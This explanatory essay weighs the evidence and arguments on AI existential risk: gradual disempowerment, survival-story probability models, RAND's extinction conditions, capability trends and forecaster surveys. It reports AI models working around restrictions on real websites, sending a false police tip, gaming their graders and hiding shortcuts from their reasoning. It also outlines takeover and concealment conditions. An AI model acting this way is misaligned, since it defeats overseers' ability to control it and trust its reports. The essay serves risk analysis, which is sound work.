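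About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Businesses produce what people want because people have wages to spend. If companies replace workers with AI, that money goes elsewhere, and businesses have less reason to produce for ordinary consumers. A company that kept people in charge out of principle would lose to faster and cheaper rivals. People might stay rich in absolute terms while making fewer and fewer of the decisions. In the worst case, they couldn't afford land or energy because AI-run businesses would outbid them.

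Ideas have needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroys its followers has tended to die out with them. AI could weaken this crude safeguard, because AI systems can write, select and pass on ideas among themselves. An idea that spreads this way could survive no matter what it did to people. AI can also produce persuasive material faster than societies learn to resist it.

States depend on their citizens for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for officials who apply the law with some discretion. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits to one that lives on oil, which can ignore its citizens because it relies less on their taxes. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might obey the order. If AI also drafts and interprets the laws, citizens may no longer understand them well enough to object.

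The oil comparison only partly supports the argument. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. But it still taxes its workers and needs them to run the country, so it can't show what would happen if a state needed neither its workers' taxes nor their labor.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy government corrects an unhealthy economy, it can move the problem somewhere else. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they now depend on the state, which no longer depends on them. Companies can also use their new wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

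This would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states explicitly that people must lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. The second loss is much harder to establish than the first.

### Would people push back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes things worse and leave out feedback that makes them better. People who dislike what AI is doing to them can organise, strike, vote or riot. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters won attention for their demands about AI in 2023. The European Union, China and the United States also regulate AI differently, so a loss of influence in one need not spread to all. In the simple model above, resistance and good institutions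 would keep R below 1.

Kulveit and colleagues think people might not notice what was happening or manage to coordinate against it. A country that limited AI might fall behind its rivals, until the most powerful economies were the ones whose citizens had the least say. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that governments may focus on visible emergencies while slower losses continue. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that a loss of cultural influence would be especially hard to notice, because culture shapes the preferences people would use to judge it.

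That last argument is hard to test. Its supporters can take protest as a sign that people are resisting, and the absence of protest as a sign that AI has already changed what they want, so no public reaction could count against it. Supporters would need independent evidence, such as people giving different answers about what they want after several months without AI-generated media.

Jedlička's examples show that a smooth, unopposed decline is unlikely, but not that the opposition would win. The machine-breakers lost, and strikes work because employers need the strikers, which AI might change. The outcome may therefore depend on whether people secure their influence while their work still gives them bargaining power. Jedlička grants that past escapes from technological traps don't guarantee future ones, and that people could permanently lose control of AI.

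### Raising the risk without being the catastrophe

AI could also make an existential catastrophe more likely without causing one directly. The philosopher Toby Ord calls something an existential risk factor if it raises the probability of such a catastrophe or makes people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which humanity would probably survive but which might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) suggests that existing AI may already be such a factor, for instance by contributing to an arms race or spreading false information.

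The effect is easy to calculate if one knows the probabilities. Suppose that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 3% if there is a great-power war and 1% if there isn't, and that AI raises the chance of war from 20% to 30%. The total risk goes from

0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.4%

to 1.6%. All these numbers are invented, but they show how modest the claim can be. It doesn't require companies or societies to collapse in a chain, and AI might lower the risk in other ways, for example by helping to design vaccines.

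### Evidence for and against a chain

Joint failures are so rare that estimating their frequency by waiting for them would take centuries. Regulators can measure dependence directly instead. They could ask 100 banks to work for a weekend without a particular AI model or cloud provider, and count how many could still make payments. If nearly all could, that supplier would be unlikely to make them fail together. If most couldn't, and had no substitute ready, the first link in the chain would seem much more plausible.

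Recovery is just as important. The argument for an accumulating danger would gain support if similar outages took longer to repair each year, or if organisations tried to take work back from AI and found that nobody remembered how to do it. It would lose support if organisations usually managed to take the work back. Researchers could also trace how many further disruptions each disruption caused on average (R), within and across sectors. If R stayed well below 1 while AI use grew, that would count against Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, whereas a continuing rise in R would support it.

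Gradual disempowerment needs other measurements, since services might work better than ever while it happens. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how well elections and other democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. They also reproduce a model in which wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before automation is complete, so wages alone could mislead. Studying individual users isn't enough either, because people who let a chatbot write their messages may still vote out a government. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in real conversations with AI models, but treats the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe as more permanent and structural.

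The most informative case would be a country where AI did most of the work and most tax revenue came from AI. The argument would be seriously weakened if voters there could still replace the government, and the new government could take decisions back from AI. It would be much stronger if policy there stopped responding to elections but still responded to them in similar countries that used less AI. Extending that finding to humanity would require evidence that no country could keep its voters in control, because a single lasting exception could help the others recover.

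## The claim that AI could end humanity, divided into steps that can be tested

US law defines existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom does. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess the worst dangers to civilisation and report on them every ten years. The official text, in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Under the Act, a disaster that sets back civilisation worldwide but leaves survivors is a global catastrophic risk. Bostrom would call it existential if the survivors never recovered.

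The Act defines threats more loosely. Its phrase "global catastrophic and existential threats" covers anything that may destroy critical infrastructure, even if it couldn't cause human extinction. Extinction itself has more than one definition. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) notes that some researchers count humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain. The research organisation RAND carried out that study for the department.

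*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes four outcomes: a catastrophe from which people recover, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, permanent disempowerment, and extinction. The last three can overlap. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead say that humanity fails to survive if everyone dies, if the population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years, or if people can no longer make meaningful choices. Under this definition, humanity survives if AI holds political power but leaves people fairly free in their private lives.

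Suppose that AI systems take control of the world's governments in 2060. How each definition classifies the takeover depends on what happens next.

| What happens next | Outcome | US Act | Bostrom | Cappelen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People regain control after ten terrible years | Recoverable catastrophe | Global catastrophic | Not existential | Humanity survives |
| War destroys industry, and the survivors can never rebuild it | Irreversible collapse | Global catastrophic | Existential | Depends on how many people are left |
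| People live in comfort but can never overrule the AI | Permanent disempowerment | Perhaps global catastrophic | Existential if it drastically limits humanity's potential | Humanity survives if people still run their own lives |
| The AI systems kill everyone | Extinction | Existential | Existential | Humanity does not survive |

Someone who gives comfortable disempowerment a probability of 20% and extinction 1% could therefore report an existential risk of 1% under the Act's definition and 21% under Bostrom's.

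### Two premises and four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues analyse an argument with two premises. One is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, which means powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival. The other is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject at least one premise, and there are four main ways to do so, which the philosophers call survival stories:

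- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** some powerful systems would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect them and switch them off.

People who expect a technical plateau argue that intelligence may not be a single quantity that can keep growing, that language models may never learn to plan, or that developers may run out of human writing to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI need not be smarter than people to be dangerous. Millions of human-level systems could be enough if they ran much of the economy and many weapons. They add that some of these objections concern the next few decades, while their argument covers a few thousand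 years.

A cultural plateau requires governments to accept that AI is extremely dangerous, give up its benefits, and trust their rivals to do the same. A serious accident might persuade them if AI had clearly caused it and no small fix would prevent another. Small accidents are likely but would not persuade them, and an accident large enough to do so is less likely. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, yet car accidents kill over a million people a year and nobody has banned cars. No ban that followed an accident has yet held back a technology for a thousand years.

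For alignment to save humanity, AI only has to be indifferent to people, like a system whose only goal is to do pure mathematics. Even that system would need computers, which use energy and materials that people also want. An AI might also resist people's attempts to control it, whatever its final goal. And an indifferent AI may be useless to its makers. If a company built a system that harmlessly flew off into space, the company would then build another that stayed on Earth.

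Oversight has to keep working for a very long time. If it had a 0.1% chance of failing fatally each year, the survival formula would give humanity a 90% chance of lasting a century but only a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years. Optimists can answer that the hazard may fall, because AI can help make AI safer. If each century were half as dangerous as the one before, the yearly hazards would never add up to more than 0.2, and humanity would have an 82% chance of surviving indefinitely. Cappelen and colleagues expect the hazard to fluctuate instead, since each new capability may bring a dangerous period before safety methods catch up. They also think developers would use any margin of safety to build something more powerful. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether AI development ever stabilizes.

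### From four guesses to one probability

The four stories work like layers of protection, and humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. Writing s for the chance that a layer holds, given that all the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is

P = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄)

Cappelen and colleagues try this with several imaginary people.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
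|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist gives each layer nine times the chance of working that the pessimist does, but the pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. Someone who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working would put the chance of destruction between about 32% and 81%.

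Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so. A person who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance still needs 75% confidence in alignment or oversight to get the risk down to 5%, because 20% × 25% = 5%. The paper considers the strong optimist's confidence unreasonable, given the difficulties that each story faces. That seems right for 90% confidence in every layer, but 55% confidence in each of the four layers is enough to bring the risk down to 4.1% (0.45⁴).

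The result also depends on how many layers there are. If people found a fifth way to survive, with a 50% chance of working after the other four had failed, every figure in the last column would halve. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete. The method is mainly useful for showing where two people disagree, because each has to defend the four numbers behind their final percentage.

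Comparing the percentages is also of very little use unless both estimates cover the same period. A 6.25% risk spread evenly over 3,000 years is a hazard of about 0.002% a year. Hubinger's lower bound for the next decade, about 1.05% a year, is nearly 500 times as high.

### Safeguards that fail together

Because each s assumes that the earlier layers have failed, the formula is still correct when failures are related. The mistake is to judge each layer separately and then multiply. Suppose that a technical plateau has an even chance, and that the world is equally likely to be careful or reckless about AI. In a careful world, a ban, alignment and oversight each have an 80% chance of working. In a reckless one, where companies and governments race each other, each has a 20% chance. Averaged over both worlds, every layer has a 50% chance, which seems to give the moderate optimist's 6.25%. The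 correct figure is

0.5 × (0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 0.8³) = 13%

or more than double. Once attempts at a ban have failed, the world is probably the reckless one, and the chance that alignment works drops from 50% to 32%.

There are other possible links besides a race. Cappelen and colleagues note that an AI in conflict with people over resources would be harder to align and to oversee. An AI that deceived its developers about its goals could use the same ability to defeat both layers.

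Success at one layer can also weaken another. In one of their scenarios, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Since nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and by 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. They suggest preparing to use any accident or near miss to win support for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

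### RAND's two studies

Willis and colleagues reviewed published research on six dangers: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Some of these have left a natural record. An asteroid about 3 kilometres wide hits Earth roughly every 10 million years, and the largest kind of volcanic eruption happens roughly every 15,000 years. The researchers gave no probability for an AI catastrophe. They called its likelihood "deeply uncertain" and found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling.

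The main conclusion of the 2024 survey of evidence is that AI makes other dangers worse. Unlike an asteroid, AI has no physical effect of its own. It could help someone who wants to cause a disaster, or influence an important system in a way that nobody intended. It might therefore raise the risk of nuclear war or a pandemic, or slowly weaken economies and governments. The survey is out of date on what AI models can do, but they still need some physical means to hurt anyone.

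A later RAND study examined whether AI could use such means to kill everyone. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered whether an AI could succeed using nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate, but not whether it would want to.

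They concluded that even a war using every nuclear warhead would probably leave survivors. They couldn't rule out extinction through disease, or through a deliberate change to the climate far more extreme than the present warming. Either would be immensely difficult, and neither could happen by accident. An AI would need to meet four conditions:

- it has the objective of causing extinction
- it controls the physical systems that create the threat
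- it persuades people to help, and hides what it is doing for long enough
- it can keep going without people to maintain it, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society collapsed

Vermeer's team thinks the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, but that somebody might build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The study is therefore good evidence that extinction would be hard to bring about, but much weaker evidence that it won't happen. Vermeer also opposes halting AI development, arguing that people value its benefits. Somebody could accept everything the team found about extinction and still reject this judgement about what people would lose.

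The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the subject, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that a very capable AI wouldn't be limited to RAND's three methods. It also argues that those who seize power rarely do it by killing everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, with 9 million people, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 in Rotterdam, or roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later by any method, however slow.

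This is a strong argument against treating RAND's conditions as independent, because an AI in control of governments could meet the remaining conditions much more easily. But it doesn't show that an AI could gain control in the first place. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and they were free again five years later because other countries had kept fighting. A worldwide takeover would leave no other countries to keep fighting, so the Observatory's argument depends on the takeover reaching everywhere.

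Cappelen and colleagues don't specify how AI would destroy humanity, but RAND's conditions supply much of that detail. Together they give five steps for a sudden catastrophe: AI is capable enough, someone or something gives it a harmful aim, it gets access to the means, countermeasures fail, and nobody survives or the survivors never recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that each step needs its own evidence. Gradual disempowerment can happen without some of these steps, since nobody has to intend harm and people may hand over the means themselves.

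### Capability

The most direct recent evidence on capability comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 this was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continues, it will grow tenfold in a year.

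These results seriously weaken the claim that language models can't plan, and with it one version of the technical plateau. They are weaker evidence about the abilities that a catastrophe would require, because METR's tasks are largely software tasks and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers testers can check. Seizing power or destroying humanity would also involve physical equipment, reluctant people and long periods without clear feedback.

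Completing a task half the time isn't enough for a long plan either. A plan with ten such tasks, each of which had to succeed on the first attempt, would work about one time in a thousand. With three independent attempts at each task, it would work 26% of the time, provided the failures didn't harm the plan and nobody noticed them.

The case for this step would be weaker if time horizons stopped growing for several years, or if models that excelled at software kept failing at laboratory work or at running organisations. It would be stronger if models managed long projects in unfamiliar settings with no one checking the intermediate results. However, even a system that is good at only one thing may do enormous damage if people connect it to something important enough.

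### Harmful aims

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides experts' fears into people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. When people use AI as a weapon, the harmful aim is theirs, and the AI may be working as its makers intended. This makes misuse easier to believe in than a rebellious machine. But hardly anyone wants to kill all of humanity, themselves included, so misuse is more likely to cause a catastrophe with survivors than deliberate extinction.

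An AI could also acquire a harmful aim without any hostility to people. It can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off, so it might seek power only as a means. Bostrom and others have argued that sufficiently intelligent systems will tend to do this. The tendency depends on how developers build and limit a system, and a capable AI won't necessarily resist control.

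Training can also reward the wrong thing. Willis and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grab a ball while a person judged its success through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which made it look as if it were holding the ball. The experiment shows that a system can learn something other than what its trainers wanted, but it doesn't show that a system would learn to want to hurt people.

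In October 2026 Anthropic found something similar in the real world. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reports that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, a model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. These cases are good evidence that a current model may put finishing a task ahead of obeying a limit, but they do little to show a wish to cause harm, because a model that was just too eager to finish would behave the same way.

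By contrast, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that its Gemini 4 Argon model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. How reassuring this is depends on how likely a model with harmful aims would be to misbehave in those tests. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has such aims, and that half of all models with such aims would recognise the test and behave well. The clean result is then twice as probable if the model is harmless, so their estimate should fall from 10% to about 5%. If every harmful model would recognise the test and behave well, their estimate should stay at 10%.

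More convincing evidence against this step would come from tests on models that researchers had secretly trained to have harmful aims. If the tests exposed nearly all of those models, a clean result on an ordinary model would be much stronger evidence that it had no such aims. The case for harmful aims would be stronger if models sabotaged monitoring even when doing so didn't help them finish a task.

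### Access to means, and countermeasures

Companies already give AI agents access to databases, money and websites, as the accident at PocketOS showed. Physical access may follow. RAND has warned that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, and has described a scenario in which AI controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies. The scenario is useful for identifying which connections to watch, but it isn't evidence that any of this will happen.

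The case against this step is that people, locks and procedures usually protect the most dangerous equipment, and owners can keep it off the internet. RAND thinks that properly applying existing good practice for computer-controlled machines could reduce the danger from robots. Anthropic's incidents show that models could reach public websites, which anyone with a browser can do. To learn whether an AI could reach anything far more dangerous, inspectors would have to test the barriers around particular sites, and a weakness at one wouldn't prove a weakness at all of them.

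We can learn more about countermeasures from the Anthropic incidents. In one of them, in July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police objected to the two months it took to detect and report this. A harmful system could do a lot of damage in that time. However, the impact was minimal by Anthropic's account, and people could still stop the problem even though they noticed it late. The company then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

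Google's result also matters for countermeasures, because a model that sabotaged its monitors would weaken the main way of catching it. The same publication describes how developers can weaken monitoring by mistake. In one training run, they accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning about taking shortcuts. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so overseers who relied on the written reasoning would have thought it was improving.

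The longer an AI has to keep a plan secret, the more likely its overseers are to discover it. If they have a 10% chance of discovering it each month, the plan has a 28% chance of lasting a year undiscovered and a 0.2% chance of lasting five years. RAND's condition that an AI must hide its actions is therefore very hard to meet if the plan is slow, and much easier if it is quick. Discovering the plan helps only if people can still switch the AI off. That will be harder if it runs on thousands of computers in different countries, or if hospitals and power stations depend on it.

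Governments and companies could test this step with realistic exercises, measuring how long they take to find a harmless but uncooperative AI system on a sealed network and whether they can shut it down without stopping essential services. Repeating the exercise with each stronger model would provide evidence against the step if they kept finding the system quickly and shutting it down without disruption, and evidence for it if detection took longer each time.

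### No survivors, or no recovery

Extinction requires far more than a terrible disaster. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. To reduce 800,000 to fewer than 5,000, an AI would have to kill over 99% of the survivors, who would probably be the most isolated and hardest to reach. This is the best argument against the step. The Observatory makes the best argument for it, which is that an AI in secure control would have unlimited time.

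Irreversible collapse can involve fewer deaths than extinction, but something has to prevent recovery everywhere. An AI that stayed in power might do that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against concluding from a long delay that a collapse is permanent, since people may still rebuild later. A low estimated chance of recovery doesn't prove that it's permanent either.

None of the three findings from late 2026 tests this step. Even if a model completed every task in METR's collection, that would not show whether isolated communities could survive a global disaster. Anthropic's incidents did little damage, and plenty of people were available to repair it. Google's tests measure how a model behaves while its developers are in control. The last step concerns what happens after both control and repair have failed, so the relevant evidence is mostly about where people live, how they would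 eat, and whether they could rebuild without the machines and suppliers they rely on now.

Researchers can study some aspects of response and recovery without waiting for a disaster. Willis and colleagues judged the question "not applicable" to AI because the ways a catastrophe might happen were too uncertain, but that seems too pessimistic. Vermeer recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the chemicals that warm the planet most, and watching more closely for new diseases. All three would reduce the danger from either an AI or a human attacker, and none requires predicting an AI's plan.

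These measures would not help with every way of losing the future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates permanent outcomes that follow a global catastrophe from those that don't, which gives

P = p(1 − Q) + g

where p is the chance of a global catastrophe involving AI, Q is the chance that humanity then avoids all three permanent outcomes, and g is the chance of reaching one of them without such a catastrophe. With invented values of 10% for p, 95% for Q and 2% for g, the total is 0.5% + 2% = 2.5%. Raising Q to 99% would lower the total only to 2.1%. Food stores and disease surveillance can raise Q, but they do nothing about g, which depends on whether people can still take decisions back from AI.

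## What history and forecasts can say about an event that has never happened

Anatomically modern humans have survived for at least 200,000 years, far longer than the few years since ChatGPT. If the yearly risk of extinction has been constant, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/200,000, or about 1 in 67,000 a year.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, made a similar calculation with two other thresholds. They considered a hazard unlikely if it made humanity's survival less than a tenth as probable as a hazard of practically zero would, and almost certainly wrong if it made survival less than a millionth as probable. They also tried longer survival records: 315,000 years, which a fossil from Morocco suggests may be the age of our species, and about 2 million years, the age of the genus *Homo*.

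| Record of survival | Yearly risk is likely below | Yearly risk is almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Over a century, the limits in the first row come to about 0.1% and 0.7%. The true risk could be much lower, and other evidence is consistent with that. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the median species in the human family lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record. The usual estimates for mammals are at most about two extinctions a year for every million species.

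### Why the record doesn't cover new technology

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade implies a yearly hazard about 900 times the limit of 1 in 87,000. The two figures don't conflict, because the record covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk since prehistory. Our ancestors survived volcanoes, asteroids and diseases, but none of them faced a nuclear war or a superintelligence, so their survival tells us very little about those dangers.

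Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use nuclear war to show how far a new danger could exceed the natural limit. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest limit in the first row of the table. The same comparison works for old dangers that modern life has made worse. If a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, then air travel, cities and other modern conditions must have made disease at least 14 times as dangerous as it was.

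We could also count technologies instead of years. Suppose humanity has adopted 100 major technologies, from fire to gene editing, and survived them all. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3% on the chance that any one of them would end humanity. That is too high to be reassuring, and applying it to AI assumes that AI is typical of the list, which people dispute. Counting the deaths that AI has caused so far doesn't help much either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are too few to show a trend, and that they involve present systems rather than the future ones that people fear.

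### Records that only survivors can read

A clean record may also mislead because nobody can observe their own extinction. Every species that studies its past finds that it has survived so far, whether its risk was high or low. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that estimating the risk of asteroid impacts or supervolcanoes from past frequencies therefore underestimates the events that leave no observers. The "shadow" is the set of histories in which nobody survived to observe the past.

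Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their limits. They assumed that a species needs time to develop language, writing and science before it can study its own record. If the hazard were high, the few species that got that far would mostly have done so quickly, so their past would be short. With a hazard of 0.1% a year and science that normally takes a million years to develop, the survivors would typically reach it after only about 1,000 years, whereas humans have existed for 200,000. In this model, the largest possible correction only raises the limit from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

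The correction is large only if science could hardly have arrived sooner. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. They also looked for signs of narrow escapes from extinction. The most severe eruption of the past 2 million years happened 74,000 years ago, yet communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most other great apes show no collapse in numbers around that time.

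The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes that the shadow biases estimates. The answer depends largely on whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. Suppose a coin toss decided whether Earth would be a safe planet, where intelligent life nearly always lasts, or a dangerous one, where it lasts one time in a thousand. Someone who counts their existence as evidence will put the odds that Earth is safe at about 1,000 to 1, because a dangerous Earth would probably have nobody on it. Someone who excludes it, because nobody could have observed the alternative, will stay at even odds.

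Humanity's survival so far does seem to be some evidence that the risk of extinction is low. Similarly, a patient who wakes up after an operation couldn't have observed dying in it, but waking up is still some evidence that the operation was safe. Some would correct the historical record because only survivors can look back at it, but this hardly matters for AI, whose record is too short to be worth correcting. Smaller disasters would also still appear in the record. If an AI accident had killed a tenth of humanity, more than 7 billion people would be left to remember it.

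### When the analysis itself may be wrong

For some dangers, scientists can calculate a risk from theory instead of counting past cases. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the risk only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory might be false, the model might leave something out, or somebody might have made a slip in the arithmetic. The full risk is

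P = P(sound) × (risk if sound) + P(flawed) × (risk if flawed)

Take an analysis that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis is wrong, and that the risk would then be 1%. The total is

0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001

or about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the calculated risk, and 99.99% of it comes from the possibility of error.

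Ord and colleagues' test case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Replacing 10⁻⁹ with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the formula barely changes the total, because no human argument is anywhere near that reliable. Adding a second argument that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first lowers the total far more. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, both are wrong only one time in a million, and the total falls to about 1 in 90 million. Physicists had such an argument for the collider, since cosmic rays have been causing more energetic collisions on Earth for billions of years.

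The same reasoning applies to the strong optimist from the survival stories, who estimated a 0.01% chance that AI destroys humanity. If there is a 5% chance that the list of four stories is badly misconceived, and the risk in that case is 10%, the total risk is about 0.5%, or fifty times the optimist's estimate.

This argument is easy to misuse. The 1% in the formula, which is the risk if the analysis is wrong, should be whatever seemed reasonable before anyone did the analysis. For a new design of toaster, that is practically zero. Using the same invented 0.001 and 1% would give the toaster a one-in-100,000 chance of ending the world, and if every new product carried that risk, we would expect about ten in a million to do so. The collider created conditions that were at least unusual, and a machine more capable than people would be stranger still, but anyone using the formula has to justify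 the number in each case.

Small probabilities are even easier to abuse when people multiply them by an enormous loss. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing them is an expected loss of 100 billion lives, so anyone who can get a listener to admit a small chance of error can demand almost any sacrifice. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God.

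People also tend to apply the argument only to reassuring analyses, although alarming ones can be wrong too. If an analysis gives a 99% chance of doom, but there is a 30% chance that it is flawed and the risk is really 5%, the overall risk is about 71%.

### The forecasting tournament of 2022

With no usable record and no agreed theory, most estimates of existential risk from AI rest on people's judgement. The most careful attempt to collect these judgements was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. Over four stages, participants answered up to 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. According to *Results from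 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. They could not reward anyone after an extinction, so they scored long-range answers by how well participants predicted each other's forecasts.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers hoped the two groups would converge, but the groups didn't. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Members of each group also disagreed widely. For example, a quarter of the AI experts answered 0.25% or less, and another quarter answered 12% or more. Few people changed their minds, although they had months to argue and money to gain.

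By the middle of 2025, 38 of the short-term questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
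| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The last column gives each outcome's likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. The same improvement in language models contributed to all four outcomes, so a combined ratio of two to four is more realistic than the roughly 65 we would get by multiplying the ratios as if the outcomes were independent. The combined ratio applies only to how fast AI improves. An expert who was right about mathematics problems may still be wrong about whether a capable AI would want to harm anyone or be able to.

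Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat members of the public, but not a simple rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their views on existential risk, so these results don't show whether 3% or 0.38% is closer to the truth. Auditors, by contrast, can check their going-concern warnings against thousands of bankruptcies, yet they still fail to warn of about half.

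### What AI researchers answer

Surveys reach far more researchers than a tournament can, but require much less work from each. The largest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 who answered this version of the question. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

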